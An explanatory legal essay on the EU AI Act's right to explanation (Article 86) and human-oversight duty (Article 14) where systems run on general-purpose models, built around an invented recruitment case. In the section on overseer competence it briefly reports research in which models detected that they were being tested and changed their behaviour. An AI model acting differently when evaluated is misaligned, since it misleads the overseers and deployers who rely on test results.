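# The EU AI Act's right to explanation and human oversight duty when the AI system cannot be followed by its users

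## What are Articles 86 and 14, and why is a general-purpose model a hard case for them?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "Omnibus"), followed on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's strictest product rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

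Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses an AI system's output to make certain decisions that affect them. The explanation must come from that organisation. Article 14 requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. Both articles seem to assume that someone can find out something about how the system reached its output, though lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much. Finding this out is hardest when the system runs on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products.

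The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives this difficulty as one of its reasons for the Act. In its introduction to the law, it says it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system reached a decision, so it may be hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a public benefit. A right to an explanation is a slightly odd remedy if the reasons often cannot be found.

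### Risk levels and roles

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starts in December 2026. Articles 86 and 14 apply to the next level, high-risk uses. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page gives recruitment and the granting of loans as examples of high-risk uses. Chatbots are one level down, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters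 and video games are at the lowest level, which carries no duties. The Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at that level.

An AI system's risk level under the Act depends on its use, not its technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), an assessment of six AI governance regimes, gives the example of facial recognition, which is high-risk in police work and minimal-risk in a consumer photo app. General-purpose models are hard to classify this way because they have no single use. The Act therefore puts separate duties on their developers, with heavier ones for models that could cause large-scale harm. A recruitment tool that runs on a general-purpose model is high-risk, but the model is not in itself a high-risk system.

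The Act divides responsibility among several roles, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines most of them. A *provider* is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Typical deployers are employers, banks and public agencies. A *downstream provider* makes an AI system that incorporates an AI model, whether its own or another company's.

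The Act's original list of 68 definitions does not include the other two roles. The *affected person* is, in context, the individual the deployer makes a decision about. The *overseer* is the person the deployer assigns to human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

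### An invented example: Ana's application

The following example is invented. An employer advertises a post and receives 1,000 applications. It uses software that a specialist company built on another company's general-purpose model. The software sends the model each application with the job description, and the model returns a score out of 100 and a paragraph of reasons. The recruiter, whom the employer has also named as the system's overseer, reads the 50 applications with the highest scores, which makes the cut-off 74. The recruiter rejects the other 950 applicants in one batch, including Ana, who scored 61.

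The employer is the deployer, the specialist company is the downstream provider of a high-risk system, the model's developer is a provider of the model only, and Ana is the affected person. Nobody at the employer has read Ana's application or the paragraph the model wrote about it. The cutoff of 74 resulted from how many applications the recruiter had time to read, not from a standard anyone set for the job, and Ana's 61 might have been enough in a weaker field.

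The set-up is close to real designs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of an Italian bank on a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model. The software first extracts structured information from CVs and job descriptions ("parsing"). It then turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. To score an applicant, it either measures how close the applicant's vector is to the job's, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them, or gets a rating from a language model. It ranks the applicants by score, and a recruiter decides from the resulting shortlist. Punzi and colleagues also cite a 2025 system, similar to the one Ana's employer has bought, in which a closed language model carries out every stage before the recruiter's decision, with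 instructions in ordinary language and no training for the task.

In designs like these, a human formally makes the final decision, but it is doubtful how much that matters in Ana's case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in every decision from one who monitors the process and can step in. It treats only the second as an overseer, so someone who must click "approve" each time, but does so without judgment, does not become an overseer by clicking. By that test, the batch rejection is not oversight. The recruiter might still be overseeing the system in other ways, such as reading a sample of low-scoring applications each week or watching for groups of applicants whose scores look wrong.

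### What each article is for

Article 86 lets people in Ana's position, who have suffered a seriously adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output, ask the deployer for an explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*). The aim is to give them a basis for exercising their rights (*Recital 171*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act). Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles that set out its reasons. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, explains that without insight into how a company reached a decision, people cannot tell whether it was justified, detect an error or discrimination, or challenge the result.

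Article 14 works earlier than Article 86 and protects everyone the system may affect. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Recital 73* adds that the overseer should be able to make informed decisions about whether, when and how to intervene.

The two articles therefore require different kinds of knowledge. Under Article 86, the deployer must explain one past decision about one person. Oversight under Article 14 starts with the provider's design and depends on a person noticing that something is going wrong, possibly across hundreds of cases, and being able to act. An overseer might have no idea why Ana got 61 but see at once from her CV that the score is absurd. An employer might also give Ana an accurate account of how it reached its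 decision without ever having looked for errors in the scores.

### Three reasons why people cannot follow a system

Writers on AI call a system "opaque" when people cannot see how it works. The word covers at least three problems, which have different remedies.

**Secrecy.** A developer may refuse to disclose how a system works, which creates a kind of opacity that disclosure would remove. Rost's example is COMPAS, a statistical tool that US state courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost thinks anyone with statistical training could assess the tool if given access, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court therefore could not verify the method in *State v. Loomis*. It still allowed the tool, but required written warnings about its limits and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence.

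While a developer keeps information about a system secret, the deployer cannot pass it on, which severely limits any explanation. The secrecy probably limits oversight less. An overseer can still compare the system's outputs with the facts of the cases, record its mistakes and stop using it. But the overseer doesn't know in advance where the system tends to fail, and that matters a good deal when there are 1,000 applications and time to read only 50.

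**Complexity.** A developer could publish everything about a large language model without helping readers understand it, because the model produces its output by calculating with an enormous number of weights, numerical values set in training. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that even people who understand in principle how such a machine functions cannot examine the whole of it, and that some systems may be opaque to everyone, including their developers. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which affects users and the people whose data a system processes, from the opacity of machine learning, which also affects experts. Punzi and colleagues accordingly treat "open" models, whose weights anyone may download, as still inaccessible in this sense.

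Some older recruitment software scored a CV by weighted keyword overlap, counting the words that the CV shared with the job description and giving rare words more weight. With such a program, the recruiter could have listed the words that earned Ana her points. A general-purpose model produces no such list. Ana's software does print a paragraph of reasons, but the same model generates that paragraph, and it may not name the factors that produced the 61.

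Therefore, if an explanation has to say why the system scored Ana as it did, complexity prevents anyone from giving one, because nobody along the chain knows the answer. Complexity is again less of a problem for oversight, since a recruiter who reads Ana's CV can judge whether 61 is sensible without knowing anything about weights.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the extent to which a model's complexity prevents useful disclosure is exaggerated. According to the paper, data scientists have rigorous methods for interpreting the outputs of complex models, and disclosing a system's objectives or training data already allows meaningful scrutiny. Opacity may also be convenient for decision-makers who want to avoid accountability, so one should not take their claims about it at face value. This seems right about much of Ana's case. Her employer could tell her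 what criteria the software applied, where the cut-off fell and that no one had read her application, and the model's complexity hides none of this. The argument is weaker on why the model gave her 61 and not 76, because knowing a system's objectives and training data does not explain a particular score.

**Competence.** The system may be better at the task than the person who reviews it. Rost argues that every form of governance he examines depends on overseers being able to evaluate the system independently, and that this becomes harder as its abilities pass theirs. The most capable general-purpose models have already passed their overseers in some fields. Rost cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, which found that they can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. He also cites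 research in which models detected that they were being tested, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjusted their behaviour. A deployer who relies on test results may therefore be relying on behaviour that occurs only in tests.

None of this shows that a model is better than a recruiter at choosing staff, and the evidence on cybersecurity is barely relevant to that question. Ana's employer bought its model because it is faster. But if it were also better, the developer could disclose all of the model's reasons in plain language, and Ana and the recruiter would still be unable to tell whether they were good. An accurate explanation would then be of little use for challenging the decision.

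A gap in competence also weakens oversight, more than secrecy or complexity does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework drawn from several disciplines, makes effective oversight depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer is able to identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A recruiter who knows less than the system may fail the second condition even with a working stop button. An unexpected score could be a mistake or an insight, and overriding it could make the outcome worse. Rost thinks a gap in competence hurts most where people have to follow the reasoning, and less where they only have to intervene from outside, which would make Article 86 more vulnerable than Article 14. He offers this pattern as a hypothesis, and his evidence for it is thin. One analyst rated six regimes, and the regime that covers the most capable models also has the weakest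 institutions, so the ratings cannot show whether the models' capability or the weak institutions cause the trouble.

With a general-purpose model, secrecy and complexity usually occur together, and they affect companies further up the supply chain than they would with software that one company had developed from scratch. The Act makes the specialist company responsible for the recruitment system's conformity with the high-risk requirements. But that company did not train the model, and if the model is closed, it cannot inspect the weights, which it could not interpret anyway. According to Punzi and colleagues, the downstream provider therefore struggles to gather evidence that its system complies, the deployer then struggles to keep meaningful oversight of it, and this ultimately affects the applicants.

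## Which uses of a general-purpose model do the two articles cover, and from when?

A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, so Articles 14 and 86 apply only when somebody builds or uses a system containing it for a high-risk purpose. If the model that scored Ana's application also drafts advertising copy for another customer, the two articles do not cover that use.

Article 6 sets out when an AI system is high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include Ana's case.

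The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May, give the most detailed official account of these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best available indication of how regulators will approach classification.

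### The uses in Annex III

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a short list of uses, which the European Commission treats as exhaustive, so using a system in one of these areas does not by itself make it high-risk. The employment list covers recruitment and selection, and the management of people already in work. The list for essential services includes deciding on public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The Commission can change the lists, but in its first review, in May 2026, it saw no immediate need to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

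The right to an explanation can depend on how a listed use is defined. The credit-scoring use covers only natural persons, so it excludes systems that assess companies. The Commission adds that it also excludes assessing a business owner's own creditworthiness to back a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. If that is right, an owner refused the company loan because of a poor score has no claim under Article 86, but would have one if the same score were used for a personal loan.

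In the Commission's view, a system's classification depends only on its intended purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each result. The law firm DLA Piper likewise concludes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. A recruiter's approval of the batch of 950 rejections therefore does not change the classification for Ana's employer.

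### The exemptions and the limit for profiling

Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system as not high-risk, even though its use is in Annex III, if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission accepts sorting school applications by the grade applied for, or flagging incomplete forms. Scoring, ranking, or labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" goes too far.
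- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making a finished text clearer without changing its conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on the individual case is more than preparation.

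None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, their reliability or their ability to do a task. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement about them. Giving Ana 61 out of 100 for her fit with a job does involve a judgement, so her employer's software is high-risk whatever else it does.

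The profiling limit can also apply to tools that check on humans. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses software to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. The software could qualify for the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, since it then profiles them.

Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. In the Italian bank's design, one stage turns CVs into structured data. Alone, that stage would probably be exempt, since the Act's recitals give converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the Commission treats linked components as a single system where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies the same rule to "agentic" systems, in which AI components carry out linked actions.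 This matters for general-purpose models because developers can easily have one model do a series of small tasks that each look procedural.

The exemptions are weak because the provider decides whether it qualifies. It must document its assessment before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, kept these duties but shortened the database entry. If the provider of Ana's software wrongly claimed an exemption, Ana's employer could tell her in good faith that Article 86 did not apply. She would then have to dispute the classification before she could ask about the score.

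### When an employer uses a general chatbot

Ana's employer bought software made for recruitment, so its purpose is obvious. Suppose the recruiter had instead pasted the 1,000 applications into a general chatbot and asked it for scores. Classification depends on the "intended purpose", meaning the use the *provider* intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the definition). The provider of a general chatbot usually doesn't intend any particular use.

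Under the European Commission's draft, if the provider's materials present the chatbot as suitable for a wide range of purposes and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the chatbot is itself high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A line in the terms of service that forbids CV screening is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the chatbot ranking candidates. The provider must then meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, and the employer is only a deployer.

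If the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, the chatbot is not high-risk when it reaches the employer. An employer that then uses it to screen CVs changes its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1). The employer would have to ensure that people can effectively oversee a system whose model it did not train and probably cannot inspect, and the chatbot provider, having clearly ruled out such use, would not have to help. Few employers would knowingly accept these obligations, but a recruiter trying to save time could trigger them.

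A company may also become the provider under Article 25(1) if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards. The first condition could apply to an employer that rebranded the specialist company's software as its own careers portal, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently.

The Commission's approach to chatbots may not survive unchanged. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that people are likely to attempt. The Commission relies partly on foreseeability to widen the intended purpose, and a chatbot provider could argue that this confuses the two. DLA Piper (2026) writes that the user, not the provider, defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose system. That is hard to reconcile with the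 Act's definition, except where the user has become the provider under Article 25.

It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. If one recruiter pastes CVs into the chatbot against company policy, that might count as misuse by an employee. The chatbot would then arguably never become high-risk, and neither article would apply. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

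Which company is the provider matters much less for Ana. In both of the Commission's scenarios, the system is high-risk and her employer uses it under its own authority, so she would send an Article 86 request to her employer. The scenarios differ in who is responsible for the system's design under Article 14.

### Where the two articles differ in scope

Article 86 covers the high-risk systems in Annex III except those under point 2, which are used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as the surgical robot. Patients treated with the robot, and households whose power is cut off by a system under point 2, therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, though other laws may give them one.

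Article 14 covers both kinds of high-risk system, including critical infrastructure, but the Omnibus reduced its reach for some products listed in Annex I. It moved machinery into Section B of that annex, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly and Article 14 is not one of them. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate EU rules on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where the product's own rules protect people at least as well. These changes do not affect recruitment software.

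### The dates

The Omnibus changed the application date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules in Article 6 and the oversight requirement in Article 14. It left the Act's general date of application at 2 August 2026. The general date applies to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because Article 113, the Act's timetable, sets no special date for that chapter.

| Date | What starts to apply |
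|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Chapter IX and so, on its face, Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 6 and 14 for Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 6 and 14 for product-related systems (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For sixteen months, therefore, the right to an explanation seems to exist, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Lawyers could interpret this in two ways.

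On one reading, Article 86 has applied since August. When the legislators rewrote Article 113 in July 2026, a few weeks before the general date, they postponed only three sections of one chapter, though they could easily have added Article 86. According to recital 40 of the Omnibus, they delayed those sections because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Neither reason has much to do with Article 86, since an employer needs no technical standard to tell Ana that the cut-off was 74 and that nobody read her application. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a practical guide that predates the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the site is obscure and the guide carries little weight on a disputed point.

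On the other reading, Article 86 cannot work yet because it depends on the term "high-risk AI system", which Article 6 defines. Until December 2027, providers do not have to classify their systems or decide whether an exemption applies. They also do not yet have to supply the instructions for use that deployers need in order to explain anything. An employer could reasonably reply to Ana that its software is not yet legally a high-risk system.

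The Commission and the national authorities do not appear to have taken a public position on this. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress after the Omnibus, several member states had yet to appoint their authorities, and only a limited number had notified the Commission of a contact point.

Article 111(2), the rule for existing systems, seems to me to favour the second reading in practice. Under the amended text, the Regulation applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III's date of application only if, from that date, the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs". "Operators" includes deployers, and "this Regulation" includes Article 86. Every system that an employer is using in October 2026 is already on the market or in service, so Article 111(2) appears to release the employer from Article 86 even if that article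 has formally begun to apply.

Recital 39 of the Omnibus supports a counter-argument. In it, the legislators describe the grace period as a way to give providers time and to spare existing systems new requirements and certification. This suggests they were thinking about product rules, not a duty to explain a decision. A court might therefore read Article 111(2) more narrowly than its wording, but the wording would be a considerable obstacle.

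### Existing systems, and what happens when the model changes

*Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, includes a table showing that the relevant date for existing systems follows the new timetable. For recruitment software, it is 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the final Omnibus, still give August 2026. Under the exemption, a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the date can go on selling other copies of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. An employer that buys Ana's software in 2029 could therefore be outside both articles because another employer bought it in 2027. This gives providers an incentive to launch before December 2027.

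Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Private employers and banks have no such final deadline. If Ana had been rejected by a tax office that used a system designed for public bodies, she could rely on Article 86 from August 2030 at the latest, but a private employer with unchanged software might never owe her an explanation under it.

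For software built on a general-purpose model, a lot then depends on whether replacing the model is a significant change in design. The Act does not define that phrase, but Recital 177 treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The first part is hard to apply here, because a system sold before the rules applied may never have had a conformity assessment. The remaining question is whether the new model affects compliance, since replacing the model in software that scores CVs does not change the software's purpose.

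There is a strong case for treating a model swap as significant when the model does the scoring. The specialist company's product is largely a set of instructions to somebody else's model. With a new model, Ana's score might change from 61 to 78, the company's measured error rates would no longer describe the product, and an overseer who had learned where the old model tended to fail would have to learn this afresh for the new one. These changes bear on requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

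The specialist company could counter that it has merely updated a component. The screens, scoring criteria and ranking are the same, and software companies routinely replace components without anyone calling the result a new design. This argument is more convincing where the model has a minor role, such as extracting dates and job titles from CVs before a separate program scores them. A sensible test would be to run a few hundred old applications through both models and see how many applicants pass with one but fail with the other, though neither the Act nor the draft guidelines requires this.

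Developers of hosted models, which customers reach over the internet, regularly retire old versions, so a specialist company may have to switch models whether it wants to or not. If each switch ends the exemption, few systems of this kind will keep it for long after December 2027. If no switch does, an employer could be using a system in 2035 that shares little with the one sold in 2027 and still have no duties under either article. As worded, Article 111(2) also does not depend on who makes the change, so a developer that updated its model without announcing it could bring Ana's employer within the Act before the employer or the specialist company noticed.

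## What does Article 86 entitle a person to be told?

The Omnibus left Article 86 unchanged. Paragraph 1 creates the right to an explanation, paragraph 2 allows exceptions, and paragraph 3 limits the article to cases where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Ana's case probably meets every condition in paragraph 1, but what the employer must tell her is much less settled. On one view, the employer only has to describe its own procedure and decision, which it can do without understanding the model. On another, the employer must also explain why the model gave her 61.

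No court had interpreted Article 86 when *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examined it for Austria's social affairs ministry, although a request for a ruling (*Yettel Bulgaria*, C-806/24) had reached the Court of Justice. With little authority to go on, lawyers have to work mainly from the text, the recitals and comparisons with data protection law.

### The conditions for asking

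The right covers a decision that "is taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. In Ana's case, the output is the score of 61 and the decision is the employer's rejection. The European Commission's service desk blurs the two when its summary of the article refers to "decisions made by high-risk AI systems". That summary is not binding, and the article also covers decisions that people make with a system's help.

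The wording makes it unclear whether Article 86 applies when one company runs the system and another makes the decision. Hospes and colleagues give the example of a credit agency that calculates a score and sells it to a mobile phone company, which decides whether to offer a contract. Read literally, the article might apply to neither company, because the agency does not take the final decision and the phone company does not run the system. Hospes and colleagues think the customer can probably claim against the agency, because the score can count as a preparatory decision. Ana would face the same problem if a recruitment agency ran the software and sold the employer a ranked list. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, adds that a company that relies on someone else's score may be unable to explain its own decision, because it does not know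 how the score was calculated.

Lawyers also disagree about how much the output must have mattered. Article 86 requires a decision "on the basis of" the output, while recital 171 uses the phrase "based mainly upon". Hospes and colleagues cite a commentary by Feiler and Forgó, who think the right does not extend to decisions that a system only partly prepares. Hospes and colleagues reject this view because recitals are not binding and the Court of Justice does not allow them to override an article's wording. They think it is enough that the output was relevant and played more than a subordinate role. Their argument is weakened by the fact that "mainly" does not obviously contradict "on the basis of", and that the Court does allow recitals to clarify a vague phrase.

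Ana qualifies on either view, since the recruiter rejected her on the score alone. Suppose another applicant, Marek, scored 80. The model's paragraph about him mentioned thin project experience, and the recruiter read his application, agreed and rejected him. Marek probably has a claim if the output only has to be relevant, but probably not if it must be the main basis, because the recruiter made her own judgment.

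The decision must also produce legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect the person. A decision has a legal effect if it creates, changes or ends a legal relationship. Ana had no contract to lose, so she would have to rely on the second phrase, which probably covers losing the chance of a job. The test comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece, therefore predicts that courts will follow existing GDPR case law.

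Finally, the effect must be one that the affected people "consider to have an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights". Nizioł infers that the person decides whether there is such an impact, so the right could apply to almost every decision made with a high-risk system. That may go too far, because the words "they consider" describe the adverse impact, and a court could still judge for itself whether the effect was significant. But Ana clearly does not have to prove discrimination before she asks for an explanation. Requiring that would be self-defeating, because she needs the explanation to find out whether any took place.

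Some commentators doubt that a purely financial loss, such as a higher insurance premium, affects a fundamental right. Hospes and colleagues think it can, depending on the kind and size of the loss. Commentators also disagree about whether "any affected person" includes companies. Nizioł thinks it does, and Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to assume so. The question has limited practical importance because most uses in Annex III concern natural persons.

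Paragraph 2 allows EU law, or national law that complies with it, to exempt the use of some systems from the duty to explain or to restrict that duty. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, defend such limits where an explanation would harm sensitive public interests, for example when tax authorities use algorithms to choose whom to audit. A private employer's recruitment seems to involve no comparable public interest.

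### How Ana learns that a system scored her

Ana can ask for an explanation only if she knows that software was involved, and Article 86 does not require the employer to mention it in the rejection. Article 26(11) fills part of this gap by requiring deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to inform those people that "they are subject to the use of the high-risk AI system". For law enforcement, a separate directive applies instead.

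This duty is wider than Article 86 because it applies without a request or an adverse result, even when the system only assists with the decision. The employer must therefore inform all 1,000 applicants, including Marek and the person it hires. Article 26(7) also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace (European Commission, *Article 26*). Ana does not work there yet, so she depends on Article 26(11).

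The employer's duty to inform Ana is also narrow. Article 26(11) requires it to tell her that it uses the system on her, but does not mention her right to an explanation. Under Recital 93, deployers should also inform people of that right, the system's intended purpose and the type of decisions it makes. Hospes and colleagues recommend reading Article 26(11) broadly enough to include these details. Dirutigliano and Baldini conclude that the Act, unlike the GDPR, imposes no obligation to tell people about their rights. They seem right about the binding text, though an employer would only need to add a sentence or two to its notice to follow the recital. The Act does not require even the basic notice until December 2027, when Article 26 starts to apply to Annex III systems.

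BEUC wants guidelines to go further and have deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. Article 86 sets no deadline, form or fee. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which an organisation must normally answer free of charge within one month and can take two more months for complex requests. A court could choose different rules.

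### The part of the explanation that is fairly clear

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". The system's role is easier to interpret. According to Hospes and colleagues, the deployer should explain at what stage and for what purpose it uses the system, how much of the decision the system determined, how far people could change the result, and whether anyone did so in the individual case.

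That last item is the most useful one for Ana. The employer would have to say that the software scored every applicant, that the recruiter read the 50 applications with the highest scores, and that nobody reviewed the rest. Writing that "a recruiter makes all final decisions" would not be enough, because the recruiter never opened her application. Every reading of Article 86 requires this disclosure, which is enough to show Ana that the claimed human decision was a formality.

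"Meaningful" is harder to define, partly because it depends on what the person already knows. Dirutigliano and Baldini illustrate this with an example from the philosophy of science about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear that he worked with it, while someone who doesn't know this needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer. Ana knows what is in her CV and probably knows the job description, but she doesn't know how the software used them, so an explanation that only repeats her qualifications would add nothing.

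### The narrow and the wide reading

The dispute is about what "the main elements of the decision taken" means. On the narrow reading, the deployer must explain the system's role and the grounds for its own decision. The employer could tell Ana that she scored 61, that the cut-off was 74 and that it rejected everyone below it. On the wide reading, the employer must also explain why the system produced this output about her, for instance which parts of her application lowered the score. With a general-purpose model, perhaps nobody knows why, and only the wide reading requires the employer to find out.

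The wording favours the narrow reading. "The decision taken" at the end of paragraph 1 most naturally refers to the decision "taken by the deployer" at the beginning. The legislators used the word "output" separately in the same sentence, so they could have required reasons for the output. Hospes and colleagues report that the legal scholar Philipp Hacker takes roughly this view. He does not think the right generally includes "feature salience", meaning which features of the input most influenced the result, but he accepts that a deployer must explain these features where they are among the main elements of the decision.

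Nizioł's view is harder to classify. She suggests interpreting "main elements" by analogy with Polish administrative law, under which a decision must state its legal basis, the outcome, and the factual and legal reasons. That is close to the narrow reading, because those reasons explain the official's own decision. Yet she also treats the opacity of AI systems as an obstacle to giving the explanation, since the deployer may not know what the system took into account. Opacity would be much less of a problem if the deployer only had to give its own reasons.

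The main argument for the wide reading comes from recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. If the model marked Ana down for a two-year gap in her CV when she was caring for a child, she might have a discrimination claim, but she could not learn this from a letter with two numbers in it. Hospes and colleagues therefore count the data behind a decision and the weight of the factors in it among the main elements. BEUC wants the explanation to cover the specific data the deployer used and how the deployer reached the specific outcome. It also wants the explanation to help people spot breaches of the Act itself, such as missing human oversight or poor validation, which goes beyond giving reasons for a score.

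Supporters of the narrow reading can rightly point out that people can exercise some rights with much less information. Once Ana knows that nobody read her application, she can complain about the lack of oversight without knowing why she scored 61. But this doesn't help her with discrimination, because she still lacks the reasons for the score.

The two longer lists of what an explanation should contain are not strong evidence of what Article 86 already requires. Hospes and colleagues take several of their components from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, which was not written for the AI Act. Dirutigliano and Baldini propose an even more demanding explanation, covering the most influential input data, the role of key features, the norms applied and a causal account of the result. They present this as what an adequate explanation could include, and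 criticise the legislators for not defining the content. Official guidance may not come soon, because Article 86 is not among the topics that Article 96 lists for Commission guidelines.

### What the drafting history shows

The Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to reduce errors and bias, and the rules on transparency and traceability to make redress possible. The European Parliament added the right as Article 68c in its amendments of June 2023. BEUC had called for such a right and counts its inclusion as a success. After the negotiations over the final text, the article differed considerably from the version that Hospes and colleagues reproduce.

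| | Parliament's Article 68c (2023) | Final Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk AI systems | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
| Adverse impact on | Health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being, other rights under the Act | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
| Content | System's role, "main parameters of the decision taken" and "related input data" | System's role and "main elements of the decision taken" |
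| Link to the provider's transparency duty (Article 13) | Express | None |
| Relation to the GDPR | Applies independently of its information and automated-decision rules | Gives way where EU law already provides the right |

Supporters of the narrow reading infer that the negotiators considered a duty to disclose the input data and rejected it. Hospes and colleagues disagree, arguing that "elements" is a broader word than "parameters", which suggests technical settings, and that people cannot exercise their rights without knowing what data a decision relied on. The first point is fair, but a broader word does not easily restore a specific item that the negotiators deleted. The second repeats the argument from purpose.

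The negotiators also removed the explicit link to Article 13, which requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer alone. Dirutigliano and Baldini, following the legal scholar Simona Demková, criticise this because the provider often holds the information the deployer would need. The criticism can also support the narrow reading. If the legislators had expected an employer to explain a model's output, they would probably have required the provider to help. Hospes and colleagues reply that Article 13 remains a practical precondition for Article 86 even without the cross-reference.

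The drafting history slightly favours the narrow reading. AlgoSoc notes that the right entered the Act quietly, with little discussion of its implications, so it is risky to assume the negotiators had a considered position. They may have shortened the list just to reach agreement.

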